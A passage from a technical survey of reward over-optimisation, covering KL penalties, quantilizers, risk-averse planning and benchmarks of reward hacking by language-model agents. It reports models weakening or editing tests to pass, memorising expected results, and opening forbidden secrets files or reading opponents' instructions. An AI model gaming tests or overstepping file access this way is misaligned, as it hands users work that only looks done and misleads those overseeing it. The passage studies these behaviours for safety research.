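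The experiment with Mixtral shows such a switch. The agent writes a teacher's lines in a conversation, Mixtral writes the student's, and the reward is how positive each student reply sounds to a separate model. An empty reply counts as neutral and scores 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats for an episode of 256 tokens, the agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to do the same, and it changed its line spacing to fit in more of these exchanges. With 10 nats, it kept silent less reliably and did not have enough budget to change the spacing. It used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which silence was the natural continuation of the text.

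GPT-3.5 judged the original model's transcripts better than the 20-nat agents' 89 per cent of the time, and better than the 10-nat agents' 85 per cent of the time. Silence was no rarer in longer episodes with the same total KL budget, even though the divergence per token was lower. A benchmark should therefore report the divergence over a whole episode. The experiment is small, with three agents at each budget after the team dropped one that had earned too little reward. Cohen and colleagues concede that it doesn't test their claim that near-optimal behaviour is generally simple, since silence earns a high reward here only because of the particular reward used.

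Some researchers defend the KL penalty because the best policy under it is a reweighted version of the original model, with each text's probability multiplied by an exponential function of its reward. The reward then acts like evidence about which of the model's texts are wanted, and what the model has already learned limits the damage from bad feedback. This is a good reason to prefer a KL penalty to none, but it doesn't answer Cohen and colleagues' objection, because the original model also gives some probability to texts in which the teacher stays silent.

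A commenter in the forum discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* thinks the penalty mostly works sentence by sentence, keeping the prose natural but hardly constraining plans, so a model can reason its way to an exploit in fluent paragraphs. A reader of Cohen and colleagues' post on LessWrong suggests that a penalty on summaries might catch odd behaviour that incurs little penalty token by token, because such behaviour may look odd when summarised. The silent teacher would be an easy first test, since "the teacher never speaks" is an unusual summary of a lesson.

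Changing the measure of distance can also make matters worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that limiting *total variation distance*, the amount of probability a policy moves from some actions to others, makes only the actions with the highest expected reward more likely, even when the base policy is perfectly trustworthy. A limit of 10 per cent would let an agent move a tenth of its probability to an action that no trusted person would take, whereas a KL limit or a quantilizer would prevent this.

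Their own remedy, the imitator that asks for help, changes the base model instead. The imitator considers every sufficiently plausible explanation of the demonstrations and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. It asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true explanation is among those considered, the imitator is no more likely than the demonstrators to take any given action. A quantilizer that used the imitator as its base distribution, with asking for help as one of the options, would then be safe relative to the demonstrators, since it would take any other action at most $1/q$ times as often as they do.

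### The gold model is also a proxy

The gold-model design is a fair test of whether an agent can handle the difference between two learned rewards, because an experimenter may treat any function as the true reward. It is a poorer guide to the difference between a reward model and what people want, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. Their gold model was trained on people's choices, and people may choose what merely looks right. In an earlier experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. A gold model trained on the judgements of people fooled in this way would reward the behaviour.

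The results do not show errors that the proxy and gold models share. Suppose one answer in a thousand is an exploit that outscores every honest answer on the proxy, and the gold model also wrongly gives half of these exploits high scores. Best-of-100 would pick an exploit in 9.5 per cent of cases, but the gold scores would reveal one in only 4.8 per cent. Shared errors make the measured peak too high and can put it at too large an $n$, so a designer who took $q$ from the gold curve would probably choose too small a value.

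The gold and proxy reward models are likely to share errors when they have a common origin. Gao and colleagues built both from GPT-3. Aouad and colleagues paired a gold model from the Llama family with proxies from the Qwen family, which should remove some shared errors, but not those that come from human biases, such as a preference for long answers. Replacing the gold model with a judge such as GPT-4 doesn't solve the problem, because the judge can also share errors with the proxy.

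The gold model is also less reliable at small $q$, where its scores matter most to the experiment. Like the proxy, it was trained on ordinary answers, which differ from the best of 60,000. An experimenter could check the gold scores by having people compare a few hundred answers at several values of $q$, on both sides of the value where the gold score peaks. If, as $q$ shrinks, people's ratings start to fall at a larger $q$ than the gold scores do, the gold scores understate the over-optimisation.

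## Coding and text-game tasks where exploits can be checked

A gold reward model can share the proxy's mistakes because both are learned. For some tasks, a short program can compute the true reward instead, by evaluating an expression, running tests the agent has never seen or searching a log for a forbidden action. Since 2025, researchers have built several benchmarks this way, mostly for language-model agents that write code or play text games.

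### True rewards that a program can compute

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and may edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle. The model can earn the proxy reward by weakening the test or changing the puzzle, and a few lines of code are enough to detect this.

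The team collected about 16,000 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. Of these, 187 (about 1.2 per cent) were exploits, which o4-mini used when it couldn't find a solution. The team then trained eight open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on the proxy reward. Two learned an exploit from this training alone. Others learned one only if they had first been trained to imitate the 15,599 attempts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, began reinforcement learning with an exploit rate near zero and ended above 96 per cent, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout. When the team removed the exploits from the imitation data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly ever cheated, and its true reward reached about 0.78.

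This experiment contains an approximate quantilizer, although Khalifa and colleagues don't call it one. Imitating only the attempts that pass is Carey's method with $q$ at about 0.97. Models trained only to imitate these attempts almost never cheated, but some cheated nearly always after further training as maximisers. However, a model that imitated all 16,000 attempts would have seen almost the same share of exploits, so the low rate of cheating is due to imitation rather than to selecting the attempts that passed.

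Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made the true reward even easier to check by setting tasks that nobody can pass honestly. They had a language model alter the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, and told agents to follow the instructions, so any pass is a cheat. One version changes a single expected result, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one. Each version has 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and 349 from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source software. For SWE-bench, they discarded any altered test that passed with the original correct solution or with the code unchanged.

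On SWE-bench tasks with a single changed result, GPT-5 cheated 76 per cent of the time, the most of the eight models tested, but it cheated on only 2.9 per cent of the corresponding LiveCodeBench tasks. An exploit's base probability can also depend heavily on the prompt. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92 per cent under a loose prompt to 1 per cent under a strict one, which told it to stop and explain any flawed test. Under the strict prompt, o3 still cheated 33 per cent of the time.

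### Automatic records of exploits

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) adds exploits to 21 text games from the TextArena collection. Alongside each game, the agent gets a simulated file system. In single-player games, the files may contain the solution or reveal a bug in the game's code. In two-player games, the agent can read or alter the opponent's instructions. The software around the game records each use of an exploit, so no person or model has to judge the transcript. However, it also flags an agent that opens the solution file but doesn't use the solution, so its records don't distinguish cheating from curiosity.

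Twelve models each played series of three games. Averaged over the four kinds of exploit, the share of series with at least one exploit ranged from 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast, with a mean of 17.2 per cent. A test of quantilizing needs the rate per game, whose mean could be anywhere from about 5.7 to 17.2 per cent. In a separate experiment with ten-game series of Wordle, models that had cheated once almost always cheated again, so the games in a series are not independent samples.

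The most useful result for a benchmark designer is that models cheated less when Roth and colleagues buried the solution file deeper in the file system or encrypted it. A designer can therefore adjust how often the exploit appears in the base distribution without changing the game. Making the games harder increased cheating in most cases.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) also found more cheating on harder tasks. The benchmark uses multi-step data-processing and programming tasks, with shortcuts of the kind that ordinary testing set-ups leave open. It scores correctness and exploits separately, since an agent can reach the right answer by cheating. Among thirteen models, exploit rates ranged from 0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On harder variants with the same shortcuts, they ranged from 1.2 to 22.3 per cent. Tighter file access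 and stricter checks cut the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the success rate barely changed.

By contrast, Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks. The two results may be compatible. Extra difficulty in Thaman's tasks makes honest work less attractive without changing the shortcut. In an impossible task, honest work never passes, so a more complicated program only makes cheating harder.

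The small differences Thaman reports between models deserve little weight. Each model attempted ten instances of six steps in each family of tasks, so the lowest possible nonzero exploit rate in a family is 1.7 per cent, yet DeepSeek-V3's reported rates by family lie between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent. The audit of the automatic labels was also small. Thaman checked 50 unflagged runs and found no missed exploits, but that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 5.8 per cent, nearly as large as the average exploit rate.

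*Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) tests the scoring program before any model runs. Four honest solutions must score 1 and forty scripted cheats must score 0. The release has three tasks, one of which repeats another with an extra paragraph of instructions. Each task comes with a card that lists its traps, the parts of its reward and the cheats each part should catch. A separate process that the agent cannot reach signs a record of every command run, network request made and forbidden file opened. The reward depends only on this record and the final state of the task's services.

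In one task, the agent must replace a leaked access key without opening a file that holds other services' secrets. Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5 opened the file in 11 of 24 episodes, usually through a broad search for leftover copies of the old key. Checking only the final state would have missed all 11 violations. When the models were given a paragraph that repeated the rule and applied it to searches, they opened the file in none of 24 episodes.

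The scripted cheats would be useful in a test of quantilizing, because a designer can mix them into the demonstrations at a known frequency. The scoring program still needs monitoring. During development, Ghosh found cheats that earned full marks and fixed the gaps that allowed them, but warns that an agent trained against the program may find more.

### Why a pass-or-fail proxy hides the effect of q

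Most of these studies measure how often a trained model cheats. A test of quantilizing has to keep the base model fixed and vary the strength of optimisation, which is hard when the proxy reward has only two values.

Suppose that on one task the base model passes honestly with probability $h$ and by an exploit with probability $e$. All passing answers tie, so a quantilizer that breaks ties at random treats them alike. If $q$ is at most $h + e$, it keeps only passing answers, and a share $e/(h+e)$ of them are exploits. If $q$ is larger, it keeps every passing answer and fills the rest of its fraction with failures. In both cases,

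$$P(\text{exploit}) = \frac{e}{\max(q,\ h+e)}.$$

With $h = 0.2$ and $e = 0.01$, the exploit rate is about 4.8 per cent for every $q$ up to 0.21, and 2 per cent for $q = 0.5$. An experimenter who tried $q$ at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01 would get the same exploit rate each time and might conclude that a very small $q$ is safe. The table compares these results with those for a graded proxy that ranks exploits above honest solutions and honest solutions above failures. True reward is the share of answers that solve the task honestly.

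| $q$ | Exploits, pass-or-fail | True reward, pass-or-fail | Exploits, graded | True reward, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% | 1% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 40% | 2% | 40% |
| 0.21 | 4.8% | 95.2% | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| 0.1 | 4.8% | 95.2% | 10% | 90% |
| 0.02 | 4.8% | 95.2% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 4.8% | 95.2% | 100% | 0% |

Best-of-n sampling reaches the same plateau. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that if each sample passes with probability $s$, and is both correct and passing with probability $a$, then a random choice among the passing samples out of $N$ is correct with probability

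$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

Drawing more samples only raises the chance that at least one passes. In the example, the chance of a correct answer is 86 per cent with ten samples and never exceeds 95.2 per cent, however many are drawn. With graded scores, a larger $N$ keeps shifting the choice towards the top of the ranking, so the result depends on how many of the highest-scoring samples are correct.

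Performance at the plateau can also be very poor. In an experiment from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model has to write twelve digits, each a 1 or a 2, and the proxy checks only the last two. If the base model wrote digits at random, a quarter of its answers would pass, but only one in 1,024 of those would be correct, and no choice of $q$ could produce correct answers more often than that.

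Over-optimisation can still appear in an average over different tasks. Suppose half the tasks are ordinary ones that the base model solves honestly 20 per cent of the time and never by cheating, and half are impossible ones that it passes by cheating 1 per cent of the time. An honest solution is worth 1, a cheat −1 and a failure 0. If the agent quantilizes separately on each task, its average true reward is 0.095 at $q = 1$, 0.475 at $q = 0.2$, 0.40 at $q = 0.05$ and zero at $q = 0.01$. Reducing $q$ from 0.2 to 0.01 adds no reward on the ordinary tasks, but it lowers the reward on the impossible ones because the agent cheats more often. ImpossibleBench alone cannot show this peak, because with no honest passes the imitator is always best, but it could if combined with the original tasks.

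Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed such a peak in real data. They sampled 200 programs per task from several language models, accepted the first to pass a limited set of tests, and used a fuller set as the true reward. When accepting a wrong program was penalised, the best limit on the number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for computing. Tasks that needed many attempts tended to be harder, and on harder tasks a program that passed the limited tests was more likely to be wrong.

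The plateau also explains why two results for Countdown-Code differ so much. An exact quantilizer of o4-mini's attempts, pooled over all the puzzles, would cheat 1.2 per cent of the time at any $q$ up to about 0.97, yet reinforcement learning on the same two-valued reward produced a model that cheated 96 per cent of the time. All passing answers get the same reward, but policies can still differ in how often they pass. A policy that always uses the exploit passes nearly every puzzle, whereas one that always tries honestly sometimes fails. A quantilizer that ranked whole policies by average pass rate would therefore have a graded proxy, and a small $q$ would favour the exploit.

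### Benchmarks with a graded proxy

An experimenter who wants to vary optimisation on a single task needs a proxy that still separates the answers near the top, and *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has one. It sets 30 programming tasks, from a 1,500-line parser for a data format to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent can run a visible set of tests, which check one feature at a time, and the proxy reward is the share of these it passes. The true reward is the share it passes of a held-out set of tests, which use the same features in combination, as a real user would. A reference program passes every test in both sets, so a perfect score is possible.

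One run shows how maximising a test score can go wrong. The agent had to write a C compiler, and a search procedure kept whichever version passed the most visible tests. An early version was a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out ones. The search instead selected a later program that had memorised the expected results. This program passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

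Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. The difference between the two pass rates, which Zhao and colleagues call the reward hacking gap, therefore partly measures incompetence. Weaker models had larger gaps. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000.

They also tracked the gap as the search went on, which comes closer to varying the strength of optimisation than the other studies do. The gap never vanished, and the largest gaps often grew. This doesn't establish over-optimisation, because the gap can grow while the true reward improves. If the visible pass rate rose from 50 to 90 per cent and the held-out rate from 40 to 60, for example, the gap would triple. Detecting over-optimisation requires plotting the held-out score itself.

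A graded proxy can turn back into a pass-or-fail one. In SpecBench, agents passed nearly all the visible tests after repeated refinement, so their finished programs would have nearly equal scores. Adding visible tests that combine features would spread the scores out again, but it also changes the gap between proxy and true performance. It cut that gap from 35 to 9 points on a database task and widened it by 25 points on the C compiler task.

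*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) offers finer scores. Agents build statistical models to predict values in a table and try to improve a public test score. Each task contains a shortcut that improves this score but not the score on hidden data. In two of the three kinds of task, honest modelling improves both scores. In the third, the labels are random, so no optimisation can raise the true reward above chance.

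Exploits are far too common in this benchmark for the agents' runs to serve as a trusted base distribution. Across seven agents, two language-model judges classed 57.1 per cent of runs as exploits, and a warning in the prompt reduced the rate only from 60.2 to 54.0 per cent. A designer would have to add many honest solutions before quantilizing could help. But the scores separate exploits from other runs well. On tasks scored by prediction error, the median difference between hidden and public error was 1.005 for exploits and 0.012 for other runs.

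Two of the other benchmarks could supply graded scores after small changes. Ghosh's key-replacement task has seven reward parts, which a designer can weight instead of requiring all seven. The designer could also keep the rule about the secrets file in the true reward but omit it from the proxy. In the published results, 21 of the 24 episodes would then earn the full proxy reward, and 10 of those 21 broke the rule. That share is again too high, but no agent opened the file in the version with the extra paragraph, so adding episodes from that version could lower the share to any chosen frequency. In TextArena's puzzles, a designer could rank wins by the number of turns. Looking through files doesn't count as a turn, so an agent that had read the solution would rank highest.

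### A proposal for running a quantilizer on SpecBench

None of these studies ran a quantilizer. The following design is a proposal. Its first task is the C compiler because that task has a known exploit.

1. Fix one model and one prompt. Let the model read the specification and the visible tests, then write one complete program without learning its score. If it could revise the program against the tests, the base distribution would already contain optimisation of the proxy.
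2. Draw 1,000 programs, run both sets of tests on each, and inspect the high scorers for memorised results.
3. Rank the programs by visible pass rate. For each $q$, average the held-out pass rate over the top fraction, breaking ties at random. The whole pool gives the imitator's score.
4. If the pool contains too few exploits to measure, replace a known share of it, such as 1 per cent, with programs that memorise the tests.
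5. Repeat this on several tasks, choose $q$ on some of them and report the results on the rest.

The same pool also gives the results of best-of-n, as in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*.

To see what the curve might look like, suppose 1 per cent of the programs resemble the one that memorised the tests. The others have visible pass rates spread evenly between 13 and 53 per cent, and held-out rates 10 points lower. The expected held-out pass rate would be 23 per cent at $q = 1$, 37 per cent at $q = 0.15$, 21 per cent at $q = 0.02$ and zero at $q = 0.01$. With 1,000 programs, the top 2 per cent is 20 programs, ten of them exploits on average. The experimenter would therefore need several pools to measure the curve well at small $q$.

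The cost looks manageable. Based on Zhao and colleagues' totals, a full run cost about $3 with Claude Code and $2 with OpenCode, but about $51 with Codex. A thousand runs with Claude Code or OpenCode would cost $2,000 to $3,200, and single drafts should be cheaper than runs with repeated refinement. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 samples per problem, though on much shorter tasks.

A bigger risk is that first drafts of a whole compiler may fail nearly every visible test, so most of them would tie at the bottom. A pilot with 50 drafts would show whether the scores spread out enough. If they don't, it would be better to start with one of the smaller programs.

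## Environments for risk-sensitive agents

A test of risk sensitivity depends on what the agent is uncertain about, whereas a test of quantilizing depends on the base distribution. The agent may be uncertain how its actions will turn out because the environment involves chance (*aleatoric* uncertainty), or it may be uncertain what the reward is supposed to measure because it lacks knowledge (*epistemic* uncertainty). It can be cautious about either, but only uncertainty about the reward bears directly on misspecification.

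### Chance in the world and doubt about the reward

Caution about proxy returns can make an exploit more attractive. Suppose an exploit always earns a proxy reward of 1.0, while honest work earns 0.9 or 0.5 with equal chance. Honest work averages 0.7, so for an agent that maximises expected reward, the exploit is better by 0.3. An agent that maximises CVaR over the worst half of outcomes values honest work at only 0.5, so for this agent the exploit is better by 0.5. If the exploit earned 0.65 instead, caution would cause the exploitation, since the first agent would work honestly and the CVaR agent would not. This could easily happen in practice, because a program that has memorised the test results passes every time, while an honest attempt may fail.

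Now take away the chance, and let the agent hold two candidate rewards.

| | Candidate A (90% credence) | Candidate B (10% credence) | Average | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| Honest work | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

An agent that maximises the average takes the exploit, and one that maximises CVaR works honestly. This result depends on the agent's credence $p$ in candidate B. The exploit averages $1 - 2p$, which beats 0.7 when $p$ is below 15 per cent. Its CVaR is $1 - 20p$ for $p$ up to 10 per cent, which beats 0.7 only when $p$ is below 1.5 per cent. Risk aversion therefore changes the choice only for credences between 1.5 and 15 per cent. An experimenter should check that the agents' credences lie in this range before concluding that caution makes no difference.

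Some work on language models applies CVaR to returns. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, RA-RLHF, that trains a model to do better on its lowest-reward outputs to reduce rare but harmful text. The paper's own method trains one model whose risk aversion users can set when they run it. Such methods can help when the reward model gives harmful text a low score, but not when it gives that text a high score, just as CVaR would not stop the boat from circling in the lagoon.

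### The lava world

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built the gridworld Lavaland to test whether an agent is cautious about its reward function. A robot has to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The training map is 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test map also has lava on 5 per cent of its cells. The designer did not anticipate lava, so the proxy reward does not penalise it, and a robot that follows the proxy literally may drive straight through it.

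The cautious robot asks which true rewards would have led a competent designer to write this proxy for the training map. Let $\tilde\phi$ list how much of each terrain a robot crosses, on average, when it follows the proxy there. If the true reward gives the terrains weights $w$, the model assumes that the designer picks this proxy with probability proportional to

$$\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi),$$

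where $\beta$ measures the designer's skill. The training map has no lava, so the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is zero, and the weight on lava has no effect on the result. A heavy penalty for lava explains the proxy as well as no penalty does. The robot learns something about dirt and grass, but its beliefs about lava stay as they were. When it then plans for the worst of its candidate rewards, it goes round the lava.

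As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, this inference assumes we know the proxy, the alternatives the designer could have chosen and how the robot plans. A benchmark can supply all three, but they may be hard to determine elsewhere.

Lavaland has four versions:

- *Side effects*: the robot has a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava.
- *Reward hacking*: two sensors agree on every training cell, but lava looks like grass to one and like the target to the other.
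- *Raw observations*: the robot sees 50 numbers whose distribution depends on the terrain. The proxy comes from a linear regression on 1,000 samples of the familiar terrains.
- *Classifier*: a program labels each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy rewards the labels.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted the runs in which the robot touched lava in all four versions. The cautious robot touched it less often than the literal one. The classifier version was much harder for both, partly because the classifier could label a lava cell as the target.

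The experiment's only baseline is the literal robot. It lacks the control suggested earlier, an agent that plans for the average candidate, so the results can't separate the benefit of inferring candidate rewards from the benefit of planning cautiously. Such an agent would cross the lava if its beliefs about lava's reward centred on zero. The measure also doesn't count the reward a robot misses by being cautious, so a robot that never moves gets a perfect score. A companion map in which the unfamiliar terrain is gold would show that loss.

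Any benchmark that uses worst-case planning also needs a common reference point for the candidate reward functions, because adding a constant to one of them can change the robot's choice. Suppose two routes score 10 and 8 under candidate A, and 1 and 2 under candidate B. The worst cases are 1 and 2, so the robot takes the second route. Adding 100 to both of B's scores doesn't change B's ranking of the routes, but the worst cases become 10 and 8, so the robot takes the first. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points: the robot's starting state, its average behaviour on the training map, and a correction for the total reward available under each candidate. Average training behaviour worked best, which they attributed to the similarity of the training and test maps.

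Another choice was whether to use one worst-case candidate reward function for the whole route or choose a new one at each step. Choosing at each step was much more reliable, because the robot works from a limited sample of candidates and then needs only one that penalises lava, rather than one that gives a low reward to every terrain. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists the same options. A benchmark should fix this choice before the comparison, because it can change the outcome.

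### CVaR over candidate rewards

Planning for the worst candidate reward ignores how likely that reward is. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* replaces the worst case with CVaR, mixed with the average as described earlier. It computes a policy's expected return under each candidate reward, which averages over the environment's randomness, and then takes the CVaR across candidates. Such an agent is cautious only about uncertainty in the reward. In the first worked example, where the reward is not in doubt, it would maximise expected return.

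The method can find the best policy exactly in a small environment. If $X$ is the policy's expected return under a random candidate, its CVaR over the worst fraction $\alpha$ is

$$\max_\sigma \left(\sigma - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \sigma - X)\big]\right),$$

where the best $\sigma$ is the return that marks off the bad tail. This expression allows the whole problem to become a linear program, much like Kosoy's for quantilal policies. A laptop can solve it for thousands of states in a few hundred seconds.

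In one experiment, an agent maintains an ageing machine with four states. In each state, it can replace parts at a fairly predictable cost or do nothing. Doing nothing has a low average cost, but the cost is uncertain, with a tail that grows as the machine ages. The agent plans with 2,000 sampled cost functions. If it maximises average return, it never replaces anything. If it maximises CVaR over the worst 1 per cent, it sometimes replaces parts in the second and third states and always does so in the fourth. Mixtures of the two objectives greatly improve the tail while slightly reducing average return.

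In the other experiment, the agent sees one demonstration on a board of white and red cells. The demonstrator stays on white cells and never visits one corner, from which the shortest way out crosses red. An agent that maximises average return takes that route. A cautious agent's choice depends on whether it considers its own return or its return minus the demonstrator's.

For example, suppose the long way out crosses six white cells, the short cut crosses two white cells and one red cell, and the demonstrator crossed five white cells.

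| | White costs 1, red costs 10 | White costs 4, red costs 5 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long way, own return | −6 | −24 | −24 |
| Short cut, own return | −12 | −13 | −13 |
| Long way, relative to demonstrator | −1 | −4 | −4 |
| Short cut, relative to demonstrator | −7 | +7 | −7 |

If risk is measured by the agent's own return (the absolute measure), the agent guards against large penalties on white cells and takes the short cut through red ones. Measuring its return against the demonstrator's (the relative measure) makes it avoid red cells and take the longer route, because the demonstrator also incurred the white-cell penalties. In the experiment, likewise, the most cautious agent crossed one red cell under the absolute measure and none under the relative one. If the red cells are the exploit, a CVaR agent can pass or fail depending on how the experimenter defines its losses.

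Both experiments score each policy on the same distribution of rewards that the agent used for planning, so they show that the optimiser works but not what happens when the agent's beliefs are wrong. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) lists sources of candidate rewards: earlier tasks, demonstrations, people's preferences between demonstrations, or a proxy reward interpreted as in Lavaland. Any of these sources can leave out the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that represents terrain only as red, green and blue values. It considers only rewards linear in those values, probably none of which is close to the true one. A benchmark should therefore include some true rewards from outside the agent's candidates.

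### Discounting rewards when estimates disagree

A large neural network cannot plan over a list of complete reward functions so easily. The max-min agent from the simulator studies avoids the list by assuming only a correlation between the proxy and the true reward. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, instead uses disagreement as a sign that a reward may be wrong. The agent trains five estimators of each action's value and receives reward scores from three simulated annotators. It ranks actions by

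$$\frac{\mu}{1 + \sigma_m + \sigma_h},$$

where $\mu$ is the average estimated value, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_h$ are the standard deviations among the estimators and among the annotators. (The general formula has adjustable weights, which cancel at the published settings.) An action with an estimated value of 10 and a total disagreement of 1 thus counts as 5.

The test environments are gridworlds with a goal worth 10, a cost of 0.1 per step and one to three traps. A trap shows a reward of 4 but lowers the true return, and the agent can go back to it again and again. These are the results on the smallest board, which has 36 cells and one trap:

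| Agent | Observed return | True return | Trap visits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 57.8 | −19.8 | 16.2 |
| Discounting agent | 9.1 | −4.0 | 0 |

The agent may deserve less credit for its caution, because the environment gives it information about where the traps are. The third annotator's scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 on traps and 0.2 elsewhere, so the annotators disagree most where the proxy is wrong. The appendix also describes every annotator's score as the true reward plus noise. If the program works that way, an agent could find the trap by averaging the three scores.

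The planted noise doesn't explain the whole result. It should lower a trap's score by only about a quarter relative to other cells. Returning to a trap every other step is worth about 40 after discounting, against 10 for the goal, so the trap would still be worth more. Singha's comparisons support this. With annotator disagreement alone, the agent still visited the trap 9 times per run, and with estimator disagreement alone, 4 times. It is unclear why the estimators should disagree so much about a cell that an ordinary learner visits constantly.

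Some of the figures also conflict. Singha reports a gap of 3.2 between the agent's observed and true returns, but the observed return of 9.1 and the true return of −4.0 differ by 13.1. An agent gets 9.1 by walking straight to the goal, and −4.0 by wandering for all 40 steps without reaching the goal or the trap. For the largest board, one table lists 10 trap visits for the discounting agent and 141 for the baseline, while another lists 274 and about 4,290, both for the last 100 runs. The reduction is about 93 per cent in both tables. The second table also lists an average reward of 1.23 for the discounting agent, which is so low that it can hardly ever have reached the goal, and an agent can easily avoid traps if it doesn't have to reach the goal.

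The formula has a flaw when values are negative. If one action has a value of −2 with no disagreement, and another has a value of −3 with a total disagreement of 1, their scores are −2 and −1.5. The agent therefore picks the second action, which is both worse and more uncertain. Singha's proof that the score falls as uncertainty grows assumes a positive value. This is another case of the reference-point problem, and a benchmark can expose it by subtracting a constant from every reward in a task of fixed length, which may change the agent's behaviour even though the best policy stays the same.

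### Measuring language models' attitudes to risk

Researchers who study language models have mostly measured how cautiously the models choose, without using rewards. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tests six models and 100 people on three tasks: steering a drone past obstacles in uncertain wind, deciding how urgently patients need care, and investing in an unpredictable market. The tasks describe scenarios without stating odds or prizes. In each, the participant first rates the danger and then picks a decision on a five-point scale from cautious to bold. Comparing the two answers distinguishes a model that misjudges a risk from one that recognises the risk and accepts it.

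The team repeated each situation 30 times. The table shows how much each model's danger ratings varied, relative to their mean, and how often the model made its most common decision at a similar level of perceived danger. Both figures are averages over the three tasks.

| Model | Variation in perceived danger | Most common decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.2% | 99.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.0% | 95.3% |
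| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 87.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.0% | 88.0% |
| Grok 4 | 16.1% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 20.2% | 96.3% |

Qwen3-Max's results in the drone task had a variation of 52 per cent, which its average does not show. Grok 4's decisions were the least consistent, especially with patients, where its most common decision made up only 66 per cent of the total.

A model that answers the same prompt consistently may just have little randomness in its output, so consistency across tasks is better evidence of a lasting attitude to risk. In 100 further trials per task with varied conditions, Sun and colleagues estimated how bold each model was at a given level of perceived danger. Five of the six models ranked in the same order in all three tasks. The exception was Grok 4, which was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Excluding a model after seeing the results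 makes agreement easier to find, but if the rankings were random, the chance that any five of the six models would agree across all three tasks is still at most 1 in 2,400. The models' sensitivity to rising danger was much less consistent across tasks.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, from September 2026, uses explicit gambles, taken from a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues released earlier in the year. The target is *constant absolute risk aversion*, with utility

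$$u(x) = -e^{-0.01x}$$

for a gain of $x$ dollars. An agent with this utility values an even chance of \$100 or nothing at about \$38. In one question, a model with \$70,000 in the bank chooses between an 86 per cent chance of gaining \$28,000 and a 78 per cent chance of gaining \$890,000. It loses everything if the gamble fails. The second option is worth far more on average, but the target agent takes the first because it is less likely to end in ruin. The benchmark calls the target agent's choice *cooperate* and the choice with the higher average *rebel*. A third type, *steal*, appeals to an agent ten times as risk-averse as the target.

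To train this attitude, the team wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character. A copy of the model with a description in its prompt acted as the teacher, and the student learned to answer like the teacher without seeing the description. The 960 training prompts were open-ended dilemmas and included none of the benchmark's menus. The table gives results in per cent. The cooperation rates are averages over medium, high and astronomical stakes, with 200 questions at each level.

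| Model | Cooperate, before | Cooperate, character training | Cooperate, training on the benchmark's format | Avoids stealing, before and after character training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44 | 54 | 69 | 60, 55 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10 | 86 | 66 | 79, 76 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19 | 39 | 43 | 68, 63 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14 | 91 | 89 | 82, 62 |

The third column shows the best of twelve descriptions and the fourth shows the best of three other methods, so the comparison somewhat favours character training. The effect on the Gemma models is still far too large for this selection to explain. A control description of someone who looks after a mineral collection raised Gemma-4-12B's rate from 10 to 22 per cent, so a small part of the gain may have nothing to do with risk. The attitude also spread unevenly, as Gemma-4-31B became much more cautious with its own computing time but no more cautious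 when human lives were at stake.

The last column suggests that the students became too cautious, but a wrong answer can also mean too little caution. In the benchmark's first stealing question, an agent with no risk aversion also prefers the steal option.

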